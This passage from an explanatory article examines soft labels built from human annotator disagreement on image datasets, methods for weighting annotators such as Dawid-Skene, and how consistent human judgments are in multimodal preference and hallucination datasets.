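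They then trained eight types of neural network on these images, once with CIFAR-10's original labels and once with the workers' soft labels. Each training run used 9,000 images. They tested the networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images normally used for training and on several sets of new photographs. The hardest set, ImageNet-Far, showed things related to the ten classes but not quite in them, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

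| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

These are averages, but soft labels improved accuracy for every network on every test set. Peterson and colleagues emphasize that the gain, measured in percentage points, grew as the test images became less like the training images. It didn't grow in relative terms, since soft labels removed about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet-Far. Soft labels changed the networks' confidence more than their accuracy, making them much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

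Peterson and colleagues also tested whether soft labels protect against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a classifier fail. A simple attack shifts every pixel by a small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Under this attack, average accuracy was about 21% with hard labels and 25% with soft ones. Five of the eight networks did better with soft labels, two did worse and one stayed the same. The loss was roughly half as large with soft labels, which means the networks were less confident in their wrong answers. A stronger attack, which repeats small steps, reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels.

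Some of this weakness may come from the images themselves. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, scored each CIFAR-10 image by

$$1 - p_c + \max_{k \neq c} p_k$$

where $p_c$ is the share of people who chose the official label. The score is 0 if everyone chose it, 0.6 for the cat with three dog votes, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. Leading classifiers' errors fell on images with much higher scores than average. Zhang and Evans suggest letting a classifier decline to answer on such images.

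### Human information or just softness

Any soft label makes a model less confident, so CIFAR-10H's benefits might have little to do with what people saw. Peterson and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then continuing on CIFAR-10H's images with different kinds of labels. One alternative was mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels without using human votes. Another gave every picture in a class, such as cats, the same soft label, which was the average of people's answers to all pictures in that class. The table shows the cross-entropy (lower is better) for two of the eight networks, measured against people's votes and against the hard labels of a set of new photographs.

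| Labels in the second stage | VGG, people's votes | VGG, new photographs | DenseNet, people's votes | DenseNet, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Class averages | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Soft label for each image | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| One vote drawn at random each time | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

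The last two rows are almost the same, as expected from the arithmetic of random votes. Networks trained on labels for individual images were clearly the best at predicting people's votes. Averaging the predictions of all eight networks after the first stage gave 0.41, so the networks' own uncertainty was no substitute for these labels.

On new photographs, labels for individual images did only slightly better than class averages, and for a third network, PyramidNet, they did slightly worse. Peterson and colleagues conclude that imitating human uncertainty matters more than softness alone. The table supports this, but it also suggests that most of the benefit on new photographs came from learning which classes look alike, such as cats and dogs, and that doesn't require 51 judgments of each image. The benefit was also in the networks' confidence. For accuracy, Peterson and colleagues report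 only that it didn't fall.

### Asking each person for probabilities

The votes of a crowd don't show how sure any one person was. Suppose everyone who looks at a blurry picture is 51% sure it shows a cat and 49% sure it shows a dog. They all vote "cat", so the soft label gives cat a probability of 1. A 70/30 split can also come from ten people who were each completely certain. With the photographs that Riedler and colleagues used, people remained confident even on statements that divided them.

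In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) therefore asked people for probabilities. Their 248 participants labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because the earlier workers had disagreed about them. For each image, participants gave the most likely label and its probability, optionally a second label and its probability, and any labels they considered definitely wrong. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the labels the person hadn't ruled out. They then averaged the answers of about six people for each image.

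Networks trained on these labels performed about as well as networks trained on the 51 votes per image from CIFAR-10H. The labels required only six people per image, but about twice as much total annotator time. Each answer took about 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click, so an image took 192 seconds with six people and 92 seconds with 51. Asking for probabilities therefore makes sense only where annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists.

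A shorter question might work nearly as well. Collins and colleagues simulated one in which people name only the two most likely labels, and gave each label a probability of one half. On the earlier workers' votes, this gave a cross-entropy of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full set of questions, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The shorter question would take an estimated 77 seconds per image for six people. Collins and colleagues conclude that asking for probabilities helps, but the difference in cross-entropy is too small to show whether it does.

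They also included a control for softness that Peterson and colleagues didn't have. They trained some networks with labels for these images that gave all ten classes the same probability and so contained no information. The table shows results on 3,000 other images, with people's votes as the reference. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

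| Labels for about 900 mostly ambiguous images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 | 0.28 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities from about 6 people | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Votes of about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.20 |

Training with an empty label improved calibration as much as training with the answers of 51 people, and achieved over 60% of the improvement in cross-entropy that the human answers gave. The networks benefited mainly from not being trained to be certain about unclear pictures. The human answers also added something further, presumably information about which alternatives were plausible.

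Individual probabilities have their own problems. Collins and colleagues point out that "50%" may not mean the same thing to everyone, and that people's judgments of probability are often biased. Their participants also put the official label first only 84% of the time, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10H. Collins and colleagues attribute this to their more lenient screening, but surely the harder images contributed too.

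### Ten datasets and 20 methods

CIFAR-10H is an easy dataset by most standards. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced DCIC, a benchmark made up of CIFAR-10H and nine other image sets. The other sets include plankton, seafloor animals, injured pigs' tails, mouse bones, MRI scans of varying quality and artificial shapes that blend from one class into another. On average, 95% of annotations matched the majority answer for CIFAR-10H, but only 65% did for the pigs' tails.

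The benchmark works in two stages. First, the researchers apply a method to some of the human annotations to try to produce better labels. Then they train a standard network on these labels and compare its predictions with the average of all the annotations for each test image. They keep the network's design fixed so that differences in the results come from the labels. They ran 3,456 experiments with 20 methods.

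Median accuracy rose from about 55% with labels for only part of the images to 69% with one annotation for every image. Up to ten annotations per image raised it only to about 72%. The predictions also came closer to the spread of people's answers, which was the main goal of Schmarje and colleagues, and they conclude that one annotation per image isn't enough. Someone who only needs the most common answer might reasonably conclude that one is nearly enough, because the last three points required up to ten times as many annotations.

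Schmarje and colleagues also kept the total number of annotations fixed and varied how they divided them among the images. Accuracy was best with one annotation for every image, whether the labels were hard or soft. With soft labels, predictions matched the spread of people's answers better when the annotations were concentrated on a small part of the images, with five or ten for each.

With ten annotations per image, simply averaging them beat most of the more elaborate methods. Several of those methods are designed to correct noisy labels, and they helped when each image had only one annotation. But they start from hard labels and treat disagreement as error, so they can remove real ambiguity along with the mistakes.

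The benchmark counts the average human answer as the truth. If most annotators misidentify a kind of plankton, a network that repeats their mistake scores better than one that identifies the plankton correctly. The average is also rough for some images, since the seafloor images have only about 4.5 annotations each.

### When there are only a few votes

Soft labels from small groups are imprecise. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a picture a dog and the rest would call it a cat, the share who say "dog" in a random group of 51 typically differs from 30% by about 6 percentage points, and in a group of five by about 20. The chance that all five say "cat" is $0.7^5$, or 17%. For a group of three it is 34%, in which case the soft label is identical to a hard one and just as overconfident.

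One remedy is to treat the votes as a sample and use the rest of the dataset to judge how much they reveal. Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, do this with a Bayesian model. For two answers, a simplified version estimates the share of people who would say "cat" as

$$\frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + J}$$

where $y$ of $J$ annotators said "cat", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how people usually divide on pictures in this dataset. If every split from 0 to 100% is equally common, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and three votes for "cat" out of three give an estimate of 0.80. If people nearly always agree, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ might both be 0.1, and the same three votes give 0.97.

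Hechinger and colleagues' full model lets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from image to image, learns their typical values from the whole dataset, and gives an estimate even for an image with one vote. It also drops the assumption that each image has one true label. This suits one of their examples, satellite images of cities, where trained experts often disagree about which climate zone an image shows. But without a true label, the model cannot identify mistaken votes, so careless answers count as much as careful ones.

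### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Plain averaging also gives a minority of good annotators too little weight. If the one zoologist in a group says "jaguar" and nine other people say "leopard", the soft label gives jaguar a probability of 0.1, which is better than the 0 it would get from a single majority label but still too low.

Statisticians had a way to weight annotators long before anyone trained networks on crowdsourced labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual clinicians make mistakes when nobody knows the right answer for any patient. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. It assumes that each image $i$ has one true label $k$, and that annotator $a$ has a fixed probability $\phi^{a}_{kj}$ of answering $j$ when the truth is $k$. The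 algorithm goes like this:

1. Make a first guess at the probability $T_{ik}$ that image $i$ has label $k$. The shares of the votes will do.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is, $\pi_k$, and each annotator's error rates:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad \phi^{a}_{kj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, a \text{ answered } j} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

3. Use the error rates to improve the guesses. Multiply the prevalence of each label by the probability of every answer that the annotators gave, and rescale so that the results for each image add up to 1:

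$$T_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_a \phi^{a}_{k,\,r_{ia}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here $N$ is the number of images, $r_{ia}$ is annotator $a$'s answer for image $i$, and the sums in step 2 cover the images that the annotator labeled. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, and Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

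Suppose annotator A is right 95% of the time about both cats and dogs, B and C are right 60% of the time, and cats and dogs are equally common. For one picture, A says "dog" and the others say "cat". The odds in favor of dog are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 8.4$$

or a probability of 0.89, so the minority prevails. Someone who clicks at random gives each answer equally often whatever the picture shows, and drops out of the calculation.

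The prevalence $\pi_k$ matters a great deal when errors are rare. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a two-answer version without it, which implicitly assumes that both answers are equally common. Suppose one rater, who is right 90% of the time about both true and false statements, flags a statement as a hallucination. Without the prevalence, the probability that the statement is false is calculated as 90%. If only 5% of statements are false, the correct probability is 32%.

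The algorithm's weak point is its assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. It has no outside evidence, so it rates annotators as reliable when they agree with the others. If B and C both mistake every jaguar for a leopard, their agreement makes them look accurate and A look careless. If the algorithm estimates that B and C are 95% accurate and A is 60% accurate, it gives a picture that only A correctly labels "jaguar" a 99.6% probability of being a leopard. A plain soft label would have given jaguar a probability of one third. Treating the most senior annotator as infallible doesn't help either, because each of that person's mistakes then counts against everyone else. The algorithm needs some images with trustworthy answers, like the feedback images that Epping and colleagues used for blood cells.

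The basic model also treats every picture as equally hard, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. *Whose Vote Should Count More* adds a difficulty level for each image and reports better results than majority voting, even when some annotators give wrong answers on purpose. The difficulty level accounts for a blurred picture that leaves everyone close to guessing, but not for one that misleads everyone toward the same wrong answer.

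The method can work well when errors follow a regular pattern. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a modified version to an AI model's repeated readings of tissue images, starting from a separate prior estimate for each case. This version recovered the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without using the correct labels.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

Models trained on one label per picture might still pick up some human uncertainty, since pictures that are ambiguous to people are often difficult for models too. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight classifiers on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small pictures of faces, each sorted by up to ten people into eight expressions. The rank correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and about 0.41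 to 0.55 on FER+.

Singh and Pakrashi also report that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight classifiers agreed while people did not. One dissenter out of about 51 people was enough to count as disagreement, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. If each person mis-clicked 1% of the time, 40% of clear pictures would have at least one dissenter. On the 5,044 images where only people disagreed, most of the classifiers got the label wrong in just eight cases. The correlations are better evidence, and they show that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to which pictures divide people. The study didn't train any models on soft labels, so it doesn't test whether doing so would help.

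Models also differ from people in the mistakes they make. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen classifiers trained on noisy human labels with people who had supplied such labels. The people were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers 85% to 90%, so training had averaged out some of the human errors. The classifiers tended to share mistakes, even when trained on different annotators' labels, and these mistakes differed from people's. Both people and classifiers did worse on images with low human agreement.

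There is less evidence for vision-language models. Riedler and colleagues compared models' answers with the five human answers to each of their 225 statements about photographs. The models answered "definitely false" less often than people did, and "definitely true" or "impossible to tell" more often. They also matched the spread of human answers worst on statements that people judged false. This is a problem for catching hallucinations, which requires rejecting statements that the picture contradicts. The mismatch is consistent with what Lan, Frassinelli and Plank found for questions about images.

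A vision-language model could match the spread of human answers exactly and still not answer truthfully, because it writes one answer at a time. If it learned the 70/30 split between cat and dog and chose its answers at random in those proportions, 30% of them would state, with no sign of doubt, that the picture shows a dog. Soft labels contain the information needed to write "probably a cat, but it could be a dog", though a developer still has to train the model to express uncertainty this way.

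### Grading a model when the correct answer is uncertain

If people disagree about an image, grading a model against one label can mislead as much as training on it. The two predictions for the cat picture, 0.99 and 0.70, both count as correct if the label is "cat". Collins and colleagues therefore used people's soft labels for testing too, though they acknowledged that people are sometimes wrong and not always well calibrated.

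Using one randomly chosen annotator's answers is no better. In DCIC's images of pigs' tails, the majority answer matches 65% of the annotations on average, so even a model that always gave the majority answer would be marked wrong about a third of the time.

The right method depends on why the answer is uncertain. If the picture fits two labels equally well, either should count as correct, or the model should get credit for matching the spread of human answers. If there is one true answer that nobody knows, as with most diagnoses, it makes more sense to calculate how well the model would do if each possible answer were the true one.

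Suppose a panel of doctors agrees on 80 out of 100 skin photographs and splits 60/40 on the other 20. A model matches the panel on 78 of the clear cases and matches the majority on all 20 unclear ones, so its accuracy against the majority labels is 98%. But if each majority diagnosis on the unclear cases has only a 60% chance of being right, the model would get 12 of those 20 right on average, and its expected accuracy is 90%. If the cases are independent, drawing the 20 true diagnoses at random many times would give a range of roughly 86% to 94%.

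This calculation needs a probability for each diagnosis, and the share of votes is one way to get it. With vote shares, a unanimous diagnosis counts as certain, so the range above treats the panel as right in all 80 clear cases. Dawid and Skene's algorithm accounts for the doctors' error rates, so it can leave some chance that a unanimous panel is wrong. But it assumes that the doctors err independently, so it will understate that chance if they tend to make the same mistakes.

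## How consistent preference data about images is

A developer needs several people's answers about the same image to make a soft label. Preference data often has only one answer for each pair of responses, and even when several people vote, the published record may show only the winner. Measured agreement ranges from moderate to almost perfect. Most of that variation seems to come from differences in the question people answered and in which items the researchers kept.

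### What judges have to decide

A developer can ask judges which of two responses is better. The judges then weigh accuracy against helpfulness, detail, style and anything else that makes a response attractive. Developers who mainly care about hallucinations can ask whether each response is faithful to the image. They can also have judges mark the words that the image doesn't support, which takes longer but shows where the mistake is.

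*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well automatic judges pick the responses that people chose. For part of it, three experts looked at an image, a prompt and two responses, then decided whether each response was correct and, separately, which was better. The pair became a test of correctness if a majority considered only one response correct, and a test of preference if a majority considered both correct or both incorrect. The chosen response in a preference pair can therefore be one that most of the experts considered incorrect.

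To count as "correct," a response also had to be free of major omissions. For example, the experts had to reject "this is a photo of a person" when the prompt asked for a long caption, even if the statement was true. Training a model on these judgments therefore rewards completeness as well as accuracy.

### Choosing the better answer

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, as its main judge. GPT-4V scored models' responses to about 82,000 instructions for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. To check its preferences, three people compared the overall quality of the responses in 200 randomly chosen pairs. The researchers repeated the check on 200 pairs from a red-teaming set, whose instructions are meant to provoke harmful answers.

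| Pairs | Two people agreed | A person and GPT-4V agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76% | 76% |
| Red-teaming | 69% | 71% |

If the judges could not declare a tie, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and the human figures would correspond to a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.52 and 0.38. With only 200 pairs, a difference of two percentage points is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

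Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can reliably stand in for human annotators. The numbers do show that it agreed with people about as often as another person would, but that is a lower standard than being right. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, that each person finds it with probability $p$, and that people make mistakes independently. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

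$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.76$$

This gives a $p$ of 0.86. A judge who always found the better response would agree with each person 86% of the time, so GPT-4V's 76% is what we'd expect from a judge about as fallible as the people. If people tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree this often with a lower $p$. GPT-4V sometimes disagreed with people because it misread the image.

Asking for a separate faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a separate judgment. GPT-4V's scores for faithfulness and helpfulness had similar distributions, and the models' averages on the two were close (one model averaged 3.44 for helpfulness and 3.58 for faithfulness, and another averaged 1.52 for both). Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that how helpful a response seemed affected its faithfulness score. The scores may also be similar because false answers are unhelpful. To save money, the researchers had GPT-4V give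 all its scores for four responses at once, which probably made the scores less independent.

People don't agree any better when no image is involved. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators compared text responses from an existing preference dataset, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.25. They preferred the same response as the original annotator 59% of the time.

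Some of this disagreement is about whether either option is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of text responses and could declare a tie. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others, the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other preferred a response. When both preferred a response, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. Dropping ties from a dataset will therefore make agreement look much higher without changing anyone's judgments.

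### How benchmarks reach higher agreement

In pilot studies by Yasunaga and colleagues, some experts objected to doubtful details. One questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the image didn't show clearly. After the researchers told the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions, all three agreed about a response's correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. When three people answer a yes-or-no question unanimously 75% of the time, any two of them agree about 83% of the time on average.

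The new rule made the experts more consistent partly by requiring them to ignore small unsupported claims. If the image doesn't show what the liquid is, calling it oil is a hallucination, and the expert who objected was right. The rule makes sense for ranking models by their serious mistakes, but not for training a model to express uncertainty.

Human comparisons also cover only part of this benchmark. The correct response comes from an existing dataset for 2,790 of its 5,211 pairs, including all the short questions about images. Any wrong answers in the source data carry over to the benchmark, as errors in COCO carried over to POPE.

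Another way to raise agreement is to remove the difficult pairs. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) took pairs from existing preference datasets, including the human-labeled RLHF-V, and kept the 3,785 on which four small models all failed to pick the recorded winner. Human reviewers then discarded pairs in which the recorded winner was worse, both responses were wrong, or two correct responses differed only in style. They also discarded pairs with poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter.

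This doesn't mean that three quarters of all preference data is unusable, because one would expect to find wrong labels among pairs on which every model contradicts the label. Northcutt and colleagues used a similar idea to search for errors in ImageNet. On a sample of 100 items from VL-RewardBench, kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, averaging 0.70. These annotators were graduate students who had worked out the guidelines together, so people who had only read the guidelines would probably agree less.

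The highest agreement comes from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), in which professional annotators compared generated images, edited images, and responses that mix text with images. Three people rated each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale of preference between the two responses. The researchers then dropped a pair if the highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart, if the average was between 3 and 4, or if the majority vote was a tie. For example, they would keep a pair rated 1, 2 and 5 but drop one rated 2, 2 and 6, because its average is 3.3.

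About half of the pairs remained, and on these the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, not counting ties. Hu and colleagues don't give a figure for the pairs they dropped. If the annotators had agreed on half of those pairs, agreement on the full set would have been about 73%, close to the 76% for VLFeedback.

Hu and colleagues compare the human figure with the accuracy of automatic judges. On these three tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the human majority on 74% to 76% of pairs. The comparison is unfair to the model because the annotators' votes determined the correct answers, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if people mostly agreed about it. The researchers had also already removed the pairs on which nine models almost all agreed. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but the 95.6% doesn't describe the preference data a developer gets before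 filtering.

### Marking the false words

Annotators who mark hallucinations don't have to balance truth against style, so they might agree more. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* with SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 responses to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators marked every stretch of text in each response that the image didn't support, and labeled it as an invention, a mischaracterization of something visible, misread text, a miscount or "other".

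Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the responses. The researchers picked half of these at random and used a model to help choose the other half, aiming for a more even mix of hallucination types. The remaining 1,600 began as 400 responses that people wrote with a deliberate mistake in each. Software translated these 400 into the other three languages, and people checked the 1,200 translations and corrected them where necessary.

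For the question of whether a response contains any hallucination, Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha that sets chance agreement at 50%, however often people mark something:

$$\alpha_{\text{free}} = 1 - 2D_o$$

where $D_o$ is the share of paired answers that differ. This makes samples with different numbers of hallucinations easier to compare, and it is easy to convert back into a percentage. For the type of hallucination they used the ordinary alpha. The last column below covers only responses in which all the annotators found a hallucination.

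| Responses | Alpha, any hallucination | Two annotators agree | Alpha, type of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 70.5% | 0.43 |
| Preselected model outputs | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

Agreement about whether a model's response contains a hallucination is therefore no better than agreement in VLFeedback about which response is better. The ordinary alpha for the random outputs would be even lower, because annotators usually marked nothing in them. For example, if they had marked something in 30% of cases, 70.5% agreement would give an ordinary alpha of about 0.30.

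The annotators agreed even less about which words were wrong. In the preselected outputs, the character-level intersection over union of two people's marks averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if they also had to choose the same type.

In one French example, a model was asked what the black sheep in a picture was doing, although there was no black sheep. It answered that the sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked the black sheep and the grazing as inventions, but one marked 90 characters in four pieces, another marked 111 in two, and the third marked all 168 characters of the response. Their average intersection over union was 0.59, although they agreed completely about what the model had got wrong. The guidelines told them to mark as little text as possible, but it's hard to say which words to leave unmarked when the sheep doesn't exist.

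Other disagreements are about what counts as a hallucination. Under the guidelines, a factual claim is a hallucination if the image can't confirm it, such as "this is a beach in Thailand" for an ordinary tropical beach, but "this is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. In cases between these, annotators have to decide how much inference to allow, and their background knowledge affects what they decide. Annotators also often disagreed with the people who wrote the mistakes, or with the preselecting model, about whether something was an invention or a mischaracterization. If a response calls a van a bus, for example, one person may label it a mischaracterization of the van and another may label the bus an invention.

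Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the response, from 65% for Qwen3-VL to 75% for Gemma 3. It was 66% for French and 75% for Chinese. Each language had its own annotators, though, so some groups may have been more careful than others.

The human-written responses also give some evidence about whether annotators judge correctly, since the writers knew what mistake they had put in. Annotators sometimes found no hallucination in a response where the writer had included one. They may have overlooked it, or the mistake may have been less clear than the writer thought.

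### Why a yes-or-no question gets a better result

People can agree almost perfectly about hallucinations under other conditions. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VHTest, a test with questions such as "Is the shape of the pear in the picture a square?" Four people independently answered 100 of its yes-or-no questions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.958. Half of the answers in the full set are "yes", so this kappa means that any two of them agreed on about 98% of the questions on average, as they would if one person had dissented on each of about four questions.

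One reason for the gap between 0.958 and 0.41 is that Huang and colleagues selected clear items. A worker wrote each question after looking at the image and checked that it had an unambiguous answer. The researchers discarded images for which no such question was possible. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, since chance agreement is about 50% in both cases.

SHEEP shows roughly how much such selection matters. The response writers had to make sure that their mistakes were visible in the image, and agreement on their responses was 8 percentage points higher than on random outputs. The same annotators judged both sets under the same instructions, so the difference must come from the responses.

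Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the format. Someone who answers a question about a pear makes one decision about one object, while someone who reads a paragraph has to check every statement in it. Suppose a response makes ten statements, and each annotator has a 1% chance of flagging any one of them. On a single statement, two annotators agree 98% of the time, as in VHTest. But each has a 9.6% chance of flagging at least one of the ten, so they agree about the whole response only 83% of the time:

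$$1 - 2 \times 0.096 \times 0.904 \approx 0.83$$

With a 2% chance for each statement, agreement about the response falls to 70%, the level for random outputs in SHEEP. So annotators can be quite consistent about individual statements and still often disagree about whether a response contains hallucinations.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a more recent study with short answers, got a result like VHTest's. Its annotators saw an image, a question and a model's proposed answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They agreed 98.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86. An alpha this far below the percentage implies that around 94% of the verdicts were the same, presumably "correct". The annotators may also have leaned towards the proposed answer, as people tend to with suggestions.

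Raters can disagree even on a simple question if its standard is vague. In *RealityBench* (2026), five or six raters judged whether video frames were acceptable as documentation of physical work. Alpha ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 across tasks, each with only about 30 frames. On frames of equipment labels, two raters agreed 90% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.58 because most frames got the same verdict.

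Changing the questions can also change how much annotators agree about the same images. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three annotators reviewed the values expressed in 60 generated images. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.62 when the questions were specific to each image, and 0.44 when the researchers based the questions on what the scenario was likely to show.

### Choosing between generated images

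People who judge generated images do a similar task in reverse, checking an image against a text. Here too, they may have to say which image they prefer or which one matches the prompt.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs images that match a prompt with images that show a more typical subject but get a detail wrong. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch visible behind it. The first image shows a cockroach and one branch. The second shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. For 900 such pairs, annotators chose the image that better matched the prompt, or neither.

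The majority chose the correct image for 91% of the pairs with animals, 86% of those with people and 82% of those with objects. The researchers had planned the error in each pair, so these percentages measure correctness and not only agreement. Agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance (kappa), averaged about 0.68. Some apparent human errors may be faults in the test, though. Two models had checked whether each image matched its description, and a person who repeated the check on 900 other images disagreed with the models' decision on 14% of them.

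Reward models trained on people's preferences did much worse on the same pairs. PickScore, which learned from users' choices in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, chose the correct image only 31% to 34% of the time, and ImageReward did so 48% to 62% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so PickScore was biased toward the more typical image.

Most of PickScore's weakness probably comes from CLIP, the image-text matching model it started from. The standard CLIP-based score, which involves no preference training, was right on just 25% to 32% of the pairs. The results therefore don't show that the people in Pick-a-Pic preferred attractive images to accurate ones.

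On the image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, ImageReward agreed with the human majority 54% of the time and PickScore 58.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such reward models were trained on images from older generators and perform badly on newer ones. We therefore can't infer from the low scores how consistent the original annotators were.

Agreement also depends on what people compare. In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 people rated illustrated stories from eight image-generation methods. Alpha was 0.78 for whether characters and objects stayed consistent across pictures, and 0.60 for aesthetic appeal. When the researchers kept only four methods whose results differed more, these figures rose to 0.90 and 0.86. The same raters agreed more because the differences were easier to see. A dataset that pairs a strong model with a weak one will therefore show higher agreement than one that pairs two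 similar models, but developers who want to improve a good model mostly need the second kind.

Some image-preference datasets can't be used to measure agreement between raters. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), only one person rated each pair of images. The researchers calculated alpha from the ratings each image-generation model received across different pairs. A high value would mean that some models consistently did better than others, not that two people would choose the same image from a pair.

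### Length, detail and style

A longer description gives a judge more to like but also contains more statements that could be false. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Lee and others, who found that models rely less on the image and more on their own text as a caption grows, and that longer captions contain more hallucinations. If people prefer longer captions, their choices could unintentionally reward hallucinations.

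Some evidence suggests that people prefer longer captions. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), five volunteers saw captions by three systems for each of 100 images and picked the best one. PAGER, one of the systems, got 78% of the votes, and agreement among the volunteers was 0.66 (Fleiss' kappa). They praised its fuller coverage and criticized another system for leaving things out. PAGER's captions averaged 412 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 257 for the model it was built from. But that model wasn't in the vote, and the volunteers also liked how PAGER's captions moved from one part of the image to another. The study therefore can't show whether they preferred the captions for their length, their coverage or their writing.

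People don't always prefer longer captions. In *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators compared captions in pairs and preferred a small model's captions to those of two larger models. They found one larger model's long captions hard to read because of their heavy formatting, including nested bullet points.

To test the effect of length, *When More Words Say Less* kept the image the same and compared original descriptions with two edited versions, one of them deliberately wordy. People's preferences followed how specific a description seemed, and length didn't fully explain them. The participants lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, so the result may not hold everywhere. The result also doesn't show whether people would notice if the specific details were false.

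Researchers disagree about whether automatic judges favor long responses. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) compared the lengths of responses that got different scores from GPT-4V and found no sign of a bias toward longer ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2024 study by Chen and others as evidence that multimodal judges favor wordy answers. Both could be right if the longer responses also contained more mistakes, since a judge that favored length but marked down mistakes might give long and short responses the same average score.

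For text models, Singhal and others showed that a reward based only on length reproduces most of the benefit of RLHF. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, nobody has found an equally clear result for vision-language models.

VL-RewardBench also can't show whether length affects people's preferences when nobody controls it. Its preferred responses are no longer on average than the rejected ones, and Li, Wei and colleagues take this to mean that length didn't bias the labels. But the reviewers had removed pairs of correct responses that differed only in wordiness, and the researchers had matched the lengths of the reasoning responses to within 10%. A benchmark built this way is still a fair test for automatic judges.

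The evidence is clearer that automatic judges respond to another feature of presentation, the presence of images. In the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some pairs contain one response with images and one with only text. GPT-5 picked the better response 88% of the time when that response had images, but 39% of the time when it had only text. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was smaller, at 18 percentage points. The annotators judged each of these responses on its own, so the benchmark doesn't show whether people comparing them side by side would also favor images.

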